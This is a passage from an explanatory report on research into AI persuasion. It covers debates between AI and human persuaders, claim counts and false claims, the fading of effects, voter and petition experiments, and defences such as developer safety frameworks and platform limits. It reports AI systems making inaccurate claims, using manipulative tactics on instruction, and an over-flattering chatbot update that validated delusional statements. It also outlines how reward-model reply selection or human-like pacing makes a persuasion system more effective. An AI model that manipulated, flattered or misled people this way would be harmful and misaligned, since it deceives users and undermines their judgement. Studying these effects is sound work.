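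Slowing the AI and shortening its messages closed the rest of the gap. A human debater took about a minute and a half to send a 54-word message, while an AI system replied in less than a second with 294 words. To match the human debaters, one group of AI persuaders had to wait about 92 seconds and write messages of about 51 words.

The waiting was easy to arrange, but models don't reliably stick to a word limit. So the researchers adjusted the limit every day to bring the overall average to the debaters' level. If E is the debaters' average length, p the share of conversations already collected and M the model's average length so far, the next day's target was

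(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

If 40% of the conversations were complete and the model had averaged 61 words instead of the target of 51, the new target for the remaining conversations would be (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words. By the end, the slowed AI had averaged 55 words a message.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the normal version, making it about as persuasive as the coached debaters. It would probably still have beaten the uncoached ones by a point or two. The normal version moved people by about 14 points on average in these two experiments, so the slowed version kept most of that effect, at roughly 10 points.

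### Thirty-seven claims or twelve

Hackenburg and colleagues think that speed helped the AI because it let the system fit more facts into a conversation. An automated system counted the checkable claims in each one. The normal AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. (Both numbers describe AI systems, so they shouldn't be read as a comparison of AI with people.)

Across the 13 human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. It also predicted which human groups were more persuasive. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and human persuaders was too small to distinguish from zero.

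The benefit of making more claims appears to level off. If the extra claims explain the whole 4.2-point difference between the two versions of the AI, then going from 12 to 37 claims (about 1.6 doublings) added about 2.6 points per doubling. On that pattern, an AI would have to make 74 claims to gain another 2.6 points, and few people would read that many.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Slowing the AI changed the length of its messages, the delay between them and the number of claims all at once, and a strong pattern among 13 averages doesn't show how any one person was persuaded. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and on feeling understood.

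Even if the claims are what persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, in which case a long list would persuade them even if the claims were poor.

In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on methods such as stories, sympathetic listening or appeals to shared values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and they were 6.0 points less persuasive than those with AI.

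The quiz experiment suggested a different cause, because Claude's lead there was partly associated with words of total conviction, such as "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern but found that their AI systems used fewer such words than the human persuaders did. The two results may be compatible. A quiz question has one right answer, so sounding certain may help more there than in an argument about immigration policy, where persuaders can offer plenty of relevant information.

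### Listeners who can't spot false claims

A persuader who wins by supplying information might leave people better informed if the information is true. According to the automated fact-checker, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Participants hardly noticed inaccurate claims. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up", and the correlation between this rating and the share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly with changes of opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did.

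The fact-checker was an AI system that searched the web, and any mistakes it made would weaken the measured correlation. But it would have to be very unreliable to hide a strong one. The participants' failure isn't surprising, because someone who reads 37 claims in 14 minutes has about 23 seconds for each, including the time to type a reply.

This is bad news for the defence that depends on the retired teacher checking what "Daniel" tells her. The quiz experiment gives some hope, because participants who caught Claude arguing for a wrong answer trusted it less afterwards. But they could catch it because they already knew the right answer, and people seldom catch an unreliable AI in a conversation about something unfamiliar.

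### Giving away a pound

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of questionnaire answers. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

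The researchers told Claude to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The difference, which is well established at between 11 and 18 pence, is safer to quote than the ratio. The canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio changes a great deal across that range.

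It is less clear what this means for ordinary fundraising. The participants were giving away money they had just received, and £1 is a small sum. They also couldn't see or hear the persuaders, as donors usually can with canvassers. But the experiment did show that AI's advantage extends beyond changing opinions to getting people to give money, even if only a little.

### What was left after ten months

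In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from all four experiments the same questions again. The 2,782 people who answered from the first three experiments did so five to ten months after their conversations, typically ten.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
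| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had disappeared. The small remaining effect was statistically distinguishable from zero, but the human persuaders' remaining effect was not. The donation effect was no longer detectable when participants received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversations. Those who had talked to Claude or to a canvasser gave no measurably larger share of it than the control group.

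The survey wasn't part of the original plan, and not everyone replied, but the researchers checked and found that dropouts couldn't explain the AI's remaining lead. With only two measurements, nobody knows whether the effect faded within a week or slowly over the whole period. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment on conspiracy beliefs that found no fading after two months, so the rate of fading may also depend on the subject.

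How much this fading protects people depends on how long the persuader needs the effect to last. A campaign that persuades a voter in January can't count on much of the effect remaining by November unless it contacts them again. But a fraudster needs the victim to stay convinced only until they send the money, which may take ten minutes.

### Results that favour people more

Other evidence makes AI look less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The combined estimate was an AI lead of 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g), with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. If it were 20 points for people's opinions in such experiments,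 AI would lead by 0.4 points, or by about 2 points at the top of the range.

This average combines very different experiments, including Salvi's debates, the Claude quiz, and older tests in which people read a single short message by GPT-3. Seven of the twelve comparisons involved single messages, not conversations. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the newest model in their data is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments, not chance. An average of nearly zero therefore doesn't mean that AI and people were equally persuasive in each experiment.

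Hölbling and colleagues tried to work out which features made AI more persuasive. When they considered the model, subject and format together, AI did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But in the same analysis, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 came out more persuasive than GPT-4. That is hard to believe, and they warn that twelve results are too few for so many factors.

A contest against trained debaters also ended nearly level. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates. (Hackenburg also worked on the study in which AI beat the champions.) Five people read each debate without knowing who had written what, and chose a winner. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. It scored higher than its opponents for clarity, confidence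 and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

### Sounding persuasive and arguing well

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (August 2026), Robinson, Williams and colleagues asked whether models that sound persuasive also argue well. They held 192 debates about government spending and immigration among 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium.

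The debates followed formal rules. For example, if one side claims that the state should pay for dental care, the other may ask why, and the first must give a reason or withdraw the claim. A speaker loses by withdrawing their original claim or conceding the opponent's. Separately, more than 3,000 people compared excerpts from the debates and picked the more persuasive speaker.

AI set-ups took the top nine places in the ranking based on these people's choices, but a student came first in the ranking based on formal wins. Robinson and colleagues write that people held six of the top ten places in the formal-wins ranking, though their table shows five. They conclude that models are better at rhetoric than at reasoning.

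The AI set-ups did worse by formal rules than by popular vote, but they did better than the students by both. All nine were in the top 14 of the formal ranking, and students took the bottom eight places. The average formal rank works out at 8 for the AI set-ups and about 14 for the students.

The formal ranking also has problems. Only 48 of the 192 debates involved a person. Each model judged its own concessions, so readily admitting a good point would have lowered a model's rank and stubbornness would have raised it. Robinson and colleagues ran no tests of statistical significance and describe the work as exploratory. Even a perfect ranking would do little to reduce the danger of AI persuasion, because a bad argument that sounds good can still change someone's mind.

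### Why the answers differ

The age of the models is the obvious explanation for these different results, but the evidence for it is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about a year after the newest model in the meta-analysis, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. In the estimates Hölbling and colleagues collected, AI went from slightly less persuasive than people in the earliest studies to about equally persuasive in later ones. But the later studies also used more conversations and fewer single messages, so we can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of the format. Newer models also aren't always more persuasive. DeepSeek v3 came out after Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had a smaller lead in the quiz.

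The evidence is better for message length as an explanation, because slowing the AI changed its output while the issues and questions stayed the same. The older results mostly fit this explanation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and without personal details it had no clear lead. Claude had a clear lead in the quiz, where it wrote about 70 words for every 14 from a human persuader. The exception is GPT-4 with personal details, which beat people while writing less than they did.

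The results also depend on who is being persuaded. Participants in Salvi's debates had to defend a side, and arguing for a position tends to make people hold it more firmly. On average, their opinions moved away from their opponent's in every version except the one where GPT-4 had personal details about them. Hackenburg's participants did not have to defend a side. In the debates with Llama 3.1, onlookers decided the result, and they could compare both sides' arguments at leisure, whereas a real target of persuasion usually hears only one side.

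Different measures can also make similar results look further apart than they are. Suppose an AI changes people's opinions by 4.6 points more than a debater does, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. A random person who talked to the AI will have moved further than a random person who talked to the debater only about 56% of the time. An advantage that is very clear over thousands of conversations would look close to a tie over 100. The 51.2% for Llama 3.1 is therefore weaker evidence against an AI advantage than it seems.

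Together, these differences explain most of the disagreement. The 2026 experiments are the best evidence on current models in long text conversations with strangers, because they are much larger than the others and used stronger opponents. However, one research group ran them, and they provide little evidence about short messages, speech or conversations between people who know each other.

### Is the contest fair?

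An AI system that sends 294 words in a second is faster than any human can type, so the debaters may have lost because of their typing speed rather than their persuasive skill. The slowed version is a fairer test of skill with a given number of words, and the coached debaters drew with the AI in that version.

Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may also have slowed people down. Nobody could copy and paste, because the researchers wanted to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker answering text messages would have prepared answers to paste in.

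Speech would probably narrow the gap as well. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at about 150. In the 95 seconds a typical message took them, they could have said nearly 240 words. An AI system can't talk much faster than people do and still be understood. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments spoke, and an AI voice might have other advantages or disadvantages.

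The unequal contest is mostly realistic for judging the danger, however, because someone who uses AI to persuade people by text does not have to give human rivals a chance. The audience is less realistic. These participants were paid about £12 an hour to stay in the conversation, whereas many people would stop reading an unexpected 294-word message from a stranger.

An operator might still slow the system down to make it seem more human. Participants rated the slowed AI 7.5 points higher on this measure. A gang that wants "Daniel" to pass for a real adviser could have him pause for a minute and a half before sending two or three sentences, and he would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

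## What makes AI persuasive, and how far it reaches

The AI systems that beat the champion debaters used instructions from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which studied what makes one AI system more persuasive than another. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

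### Size, training, instructions and personal details

The study estimated how many points each change added to the persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's general training | 1.6 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, with open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A reward model that picks each reply, with commercial models | 0.6 |
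| Training the model to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but the study estimates that training a model with a hundred times as much computation would add only about 3.2 points. A later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier one, thought to be the same size, because OpenAI had trained it differently after the general phase. The later version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, and the company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

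Instructions also had a substantial effect. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two methods that human campaigners favour did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening.

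Personal details made the models only slightly more persuasive. Some versions were given the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and others were also trained on data about age, party and similar characteristics, but no method added as much as a full point. This fits the corrected analysis of Salvi's debates, in which the benefit of personal details was uncertain. Even the models without these details could respond to whatever the participant wrote, so responding to the listener may still help.

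*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But it found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the levers study a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a single message. The levers study is probably the better guide on interaction because it was much larger.

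### Picking one reply out of twelve

A reward model scores another model's output. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained theirs, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. It learned to use the conversation so far to predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

Suppose a participant writes that free school meals cost too much. The persuading model drafts 12 replies. One might give figures on children's health, another might question her estimate of the cost, and a third might tell a story about a hungry pupil. The reward model predicts how much each reply would change her view, and the system sends the one with the largest predicted effect. When she answers, the system repeats the process.

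How much this helps depends on how much the drafts differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft. With 20 drafts, which the researchers used in a later experiment, the gain is only slightly larger, at about 1.9. If a model writes 12 nearly identical replies, the best will be barely more persuasive than the others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less because their answers tend to be more consistent.

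The persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with few resources could build very persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

That conclusion is reasonable but goes slightly too far, because GPT-4o chose the small model's replies. Anyone who wanted to avoid OpenAI altogether would have to train an open-weight model to choose them, and would need thousands of conversations with known results. AISI doesn't allow the release of most transcripts from the later contest between AI and humans, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used to train persuasion models, as Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues explain. A fraud gang might not need these transcripts, since it would have its own record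 of which victims paid.

### More claims, and more false ones

In the levers study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the open-weight models, the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that a model made to keep producing claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

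The researchers found no sign that false claims added to persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims, so the false claims may just be a by-product of making so many. They also told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations raised its accuracy by about 5 points without making it less persuasive, so a developer doesn't necessarily have to choose between accuracy and persuasiveness.

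By the study's estimate, combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Such a system made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average system made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore hear about 6.6 false claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 true ones instead of 4.7, and whether she ends up better informed depends on which claims she remembers.

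### Arguing for the other side

An operator can tell a model to argue for a position that it would normally reject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether models are less persuasive when they do this. They asked four models 300 questions without a factual answer, such as moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model gave the same answer when the wording changed. "Belief" here means only such a stable answer. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question.

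The models won more often when they defended the answer they had given beforehand. But when another model compared arguments from the same debater, it rated the ones against the debater's own answer higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged these debates, rather than people. It may have shared many of the debaters' opinions, because language models learn from similar text. If so, the debaters may have won because the judge already agreed with them. When the debaters could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favour, even when it contradicted their earlier answer. The experiment gives little reason to expect that a model's stated views will protect a human listener from being persuaded by that model.

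### Voters in three countries

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policy. In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this with experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. A chatbot argued for one of the two main candidates, and participants knew it would try to persuade them. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and acknowledge the other person's views.

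In the United States, 2,306 people took part, about two months before the election. According to Waldron, the chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The one that supported Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The larger shift is about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

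Americans had known Trump for years and may have had firmer opinions about him, but the experiments don't establish why the countries differed. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the effect also reached double digits in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most voters have probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, and conversations about policy were more persuasive than those about personality. Most of the claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported the candidate on the right, despite instructions to stick to facts.

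### Changing minds and getting signatures

Campaigns often want people to act, and a message that changes opinions may not be the best way to get them to. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which AI systems asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address.

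Compared with a control group, the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed the most opinions didn't get the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second.

With so few versions to compare, these figures are very imprecise. The first result is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.5, and the second with one of nearly 0.8. The results for individual strategies are more convincing. In the first experiment, instructing the AI to give information had nearly three times the effect of other instructions on support for the petition, but about the same effect on signing. In the second, it increased signing by 16.2 points, the least of eight strategies. A strategy that let the AI combine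 all the methods increased signing the most, by 23.7 points.

One reason may be that different people responded. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. An AI system can therefore help a campaign by getting existing supporters to act, even if it changes nobody's mind. But signing a petition is easy, and the experiments don't show that the same conversations would get anyone to vote.

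### Dialogues that correct false beliefs

AI persuasion can also correct mistaken beliefs, as it did in the GPT-4 experiment on conspiracy theories. Participants first described the theory and why they found it convincing, so the model could respond to their actual reasons, whereas someone writing a leaflet has to guess each reader's reasons.

Waldron describes a later experiment in which the AI's arguments still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that the arguments themselves persuaded people, and that they weren't simply deferring to a machine they took to be neutral. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which language models persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the effect depends heavily on what the operator asks the model to do.

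### Campaigns and covert operations in 2026

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections that a growing number of campaigns were using AI systems to exchange text messages with voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one although he describes himself as "pretty against AI". The systems work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations in a day. They record what voters care about, and some try to change voters' minds.

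Campaigns and their supporters also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans. Political strategists and analysts quoted in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the advertisements had made little difference, and many of the candidates the advertisements supported lost. Neither the opinions nor the losses establish how much effect the advertisements had, because those candidates might have lost by more without them. They are also weak evidence about conversational AI, because viewers can't have a conversation with a video.

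Covert influence operations, in which the people behind a message hide who they are, are harder to study. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues write that such operations now reportedly use AI for two-way conversations with the public, but give no figures for how many people replied or changed their minds. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models and said this use didn't appear to have gained them much of an audience. Those operations mainly produced posts, comments and articles, so their limited reach may not predict how well conversations would work. The operations that companies catch may also be the less skilful ones.

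### If two people in a hundred reply

Laboratory effects are averages among people who took part in the conversation. To estimate the effect on everyone a campaign contacts, we have to multiply by the share who do so:

average shift = share who hold a full conversation × effect on those people

**Assumption:** 2% of the people contacted hold a full conversation. This figure is invented for the example.

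With the 12.9-point effect from the contest against human persuaders, the contacted population moves by

0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points

Five to ten months later, when the effect has fallen to 1.9 points, the average is

0.02 × 1.9 ≈ 0.04 points

The calculation assumes that the other 98% don't change their views, and that people who answer an unexpected message respond like paid participants. Either assumption could be wrong, since an irritating message might turn people against its position, and those who reply to a political text may already agree with it.

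An advertisement that moved its viewers by only 0.3 points would have the same average effect if 86% of the population watched it. So a modest message that nearly everyone sees can match a very persuasive conversation that few people want to have. Low participation also limits how much these conversations can correct false beliefs. If 2% of believers in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system and their belief fell by 16.5 points, as in the GPT-4 experiment, average belief among all believers would fall by about 0.33 points.

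AI may change the amount of labour persuasion takes more than it changes the average effect. Professional canvassers, who have a 6.9-point effect, would move the same population by 0.14 points, only 0.12 points less than the AI. But if the campaign contacted a million people, it would need 20,000 conversations. At 14 minutes each, canvassers talking to one person at a time would need about 4,700 hours. An AI system that holds 5,000 conversations a day would finish in four days.

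### Talking to the same person again

Repeated conversations could make up for some of the fading. In the levers study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the voter experiments. In the contest with human persuaders, about 15% remained after five to ten months. These were different experiments, but together they suggest that much of the loss happens in the first few weeks.

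Suppose a voter has one conversation a month, each adds 12.9 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect survives to the next month. Right after each conversation, the total would approach

12.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 21.5 points

If 2% of the people contacted kept this up, the population's average would be 0.43 points instead of 0.26. But each new conversation might add less than the last, because the voter has already heard the best arguments and their opinion has less room to shift. People might also stop replying.

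Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. The nearest measurement is in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, which reports increasingly large shifts in opinions and voting preferences after repeated contact with similarly biased online content. In one of its experiments, participants asked a simulated voice assistant about two Australian candidates up to three times. They chose their questions from a list, so the experiment was quite different from a debate with a chatbot that answers objections.

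### When a few hundred votes decide

Small shifts matter more in a close election. Suppose a million people vote and the winner leads by 1,000 votes. Each voter who switches from the winner to the loser cuts that lead by two, so just over 500 switches would have changed the result. If the losing campaign had held 20,000 conversations, it would have needed about one switch for every 40.

We can't infer from an average shift how many people would change sides. A likely Trump voter who moves from 5 to 9 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump. On policy questions, AI systems changed people's sides quite often. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI won over 48% of those who initially opposed its position, while the different groups of humans won over 24–34%. But the US experiment suggests that opinions about well-known candidates move much less.

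People also differ in how they respond. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) asked participants for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Of the 84 people compared, 44 barely changed their opinions. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partly back. This suggests that an average shift of 10 points may describe very few individuals. It doesn't prove that there are two types of listener, because the statistical method would have split almost any set of people into two groups.

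A rival campaign can use the same tools. If both sides reach equally many voters and persuade them equally well, the effects roughly cancel out, so a side gains an advantage only if it reaches more people or has a better system. The voter experiments measured preferences and voting intentions, not actual votes, so any estimate of how many votes an AI campaign can win is still a guess.

### An assistant people already use

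A chatbot that people consult every day doesn't have to persuade them to start a conversation. McQue reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that some chatbots recommend candidates (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). But only 8% of US adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election, according to a Pew survey described by Bode and Groome (*What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026).

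An assistant that favoured one party and moved that 8% by an average of 3.2 points would have the same effect on the whole population as moving our 2% by 12.9 points. It might not need to argue, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite research in which ordinary exchanges with chatbots shifted political views. They also point out that developers decide which positions their models will argue for, so developers could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the models.

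Campaigns are also trying to influence these answers. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that encourages people to stand for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. He isn't a neutral judge, because he leads the team that built a system called CampSight, and he offers no measurement of the effect on voters.

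Bode and Groome report that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of the queries in two collections, and that users wanted facts much more often than advice on whom to vote for. The persuasion experiments don't measure the effect of months of slightly slanted answers from a trusted assistant. Trust built over many useful answers could make an assistant more persuasive than a stranger in an experiment.

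An assistant can also mislead voters without favouring anyone. In an audit that Bode and Groome describe, answers to most questions about when, where and how to vote were right about 92–95% of the time. If 8% of roughly 267 million American adults each asked one such question, between 1.1 and 1.7 million would get a wrong answer. The models were less accurate when people asked in Spanish.

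## Defences against persuasion and manipulation

A developer can correct a chatbot that gives the wrong voting deadline, but a persuasive message is harder to defend against because every fact in it may be true. Defences are possible in the model that produces the message, in the website or messaging service that delivers it, and in the competing information that listeners hear.

### What the model refuses to do

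Developers can train a model not to deceive or manipulate people by rewarding honest replies and penalising manipulative ones. How much this protects people depends on how much of the model's persuasiveness comes from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in nine studies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

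Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a dietary supplement with the model, which had secret instructions to favour one side. The researchers told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and another not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model.

In the policy conversations, an automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8% of the other version's. Both versions changed more opinions than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. So on these topics, a rule against manipulation would make the conversation more honest without making it much less persuasive. The rule mattered more for supplements, where the manipulative version was better at getting people to switch their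 preference than the other version or the cards.

A developer also can't assume that a result from one country holds in another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Training for accuracy targets false claims, which listeners rarely notice. The levers study found that some training can make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive. But an accurate model can still leave out every fact that favours the other side. A gang with an open-weight model can also remove both kinds of training.

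### When a developer should worry

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety policy (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this results in additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

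The policy gives no number for "substantially", and the company calls the threshold exploratory. A model that moves opinions by 13 points, as the AI systems did against human persuaders, might meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on who uses it, how many people they reach and what they want those people to do. Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and small commitments, such as giving up part of a bonus, so Google DeepMind still has to judge what those results imply about severe harm. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), the company cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere.

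If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it widely. The company may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. This makes sense for one company, since its release would add little danger if such models were already available. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could use the others' releases to justify its own. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, also criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

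Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for the weights of such a model, partly because harm from manipulation would develop slowly and partly because it thinks "social defenses" could work. The company therefore relies on platforms, listeners and institutions to counter manipulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it later rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. In 2024, it had rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The revised framework focuses on new, measurable risks of severe harm that would be instantaneous or irreversible. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

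OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because most persuasion is slow and people can change their minds back. But investigations of misuse begin only after people have used a model, and they can miss harm that nobody intended. Later that month, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the system excessively flattering. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that the updated system also readily validated harmful or delusional statements. Keeping the persuasion category might not have prevented this, because a test of how well a model argues doesn't measure how readily it agrees with users.

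Other developers still test for manipulation before release. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists it among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such risk management remains voluntary.

### Who can send messages, and how fast

A messaging service can limit how many people an account reaches. In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding widely spread messages to more than one chat at a time, and reported that such forwards fell by 70%. But WhatsApp didn't measure what people believed, and an AI system can avoid the limit by writing a new message for each recipient.

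Limiting contact with strangers would be more relevant. Suppose a service allows each account 50 new contacts a day. A campaign to reach a million people in 30 days would need about 667 accounts, so the limit helps only if accounts are hard to get.

Proof of personhood is meant to make accounts harder for the campaign to get. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a trusted organisation checks that someone is a real person and gives them one digital credential. The person can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing who they are, and the website can allow one account per credential. But the credential doesn't prove that its holder writes the account's messages. If people rented out their credentials for $20 each, the campaign would pay about $13,000 for its 667 accounts. Such systems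 could also exclude people who can't or won't go through the check. There is little evidence on how much these systems would reduce persuasion.

A platform could also limit the speed and length of messages. In the contest with coached debaters, such limits removed the AI's lead but left most of its persuasive effect. Nobody has tested them as a policy. They would do little to reduce a campaign's reach, because it could run thousands of slow conversations at once.

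A general limit would slow useful information too. Someone who asked a chatbot how to treat a burn would wait a minute and a half for about 50 words. A platform could avoid most of that delay by applying the limit only to accounts that write to strangers, not to the assistants people choose to consult.

### Labels that people believe and ignore

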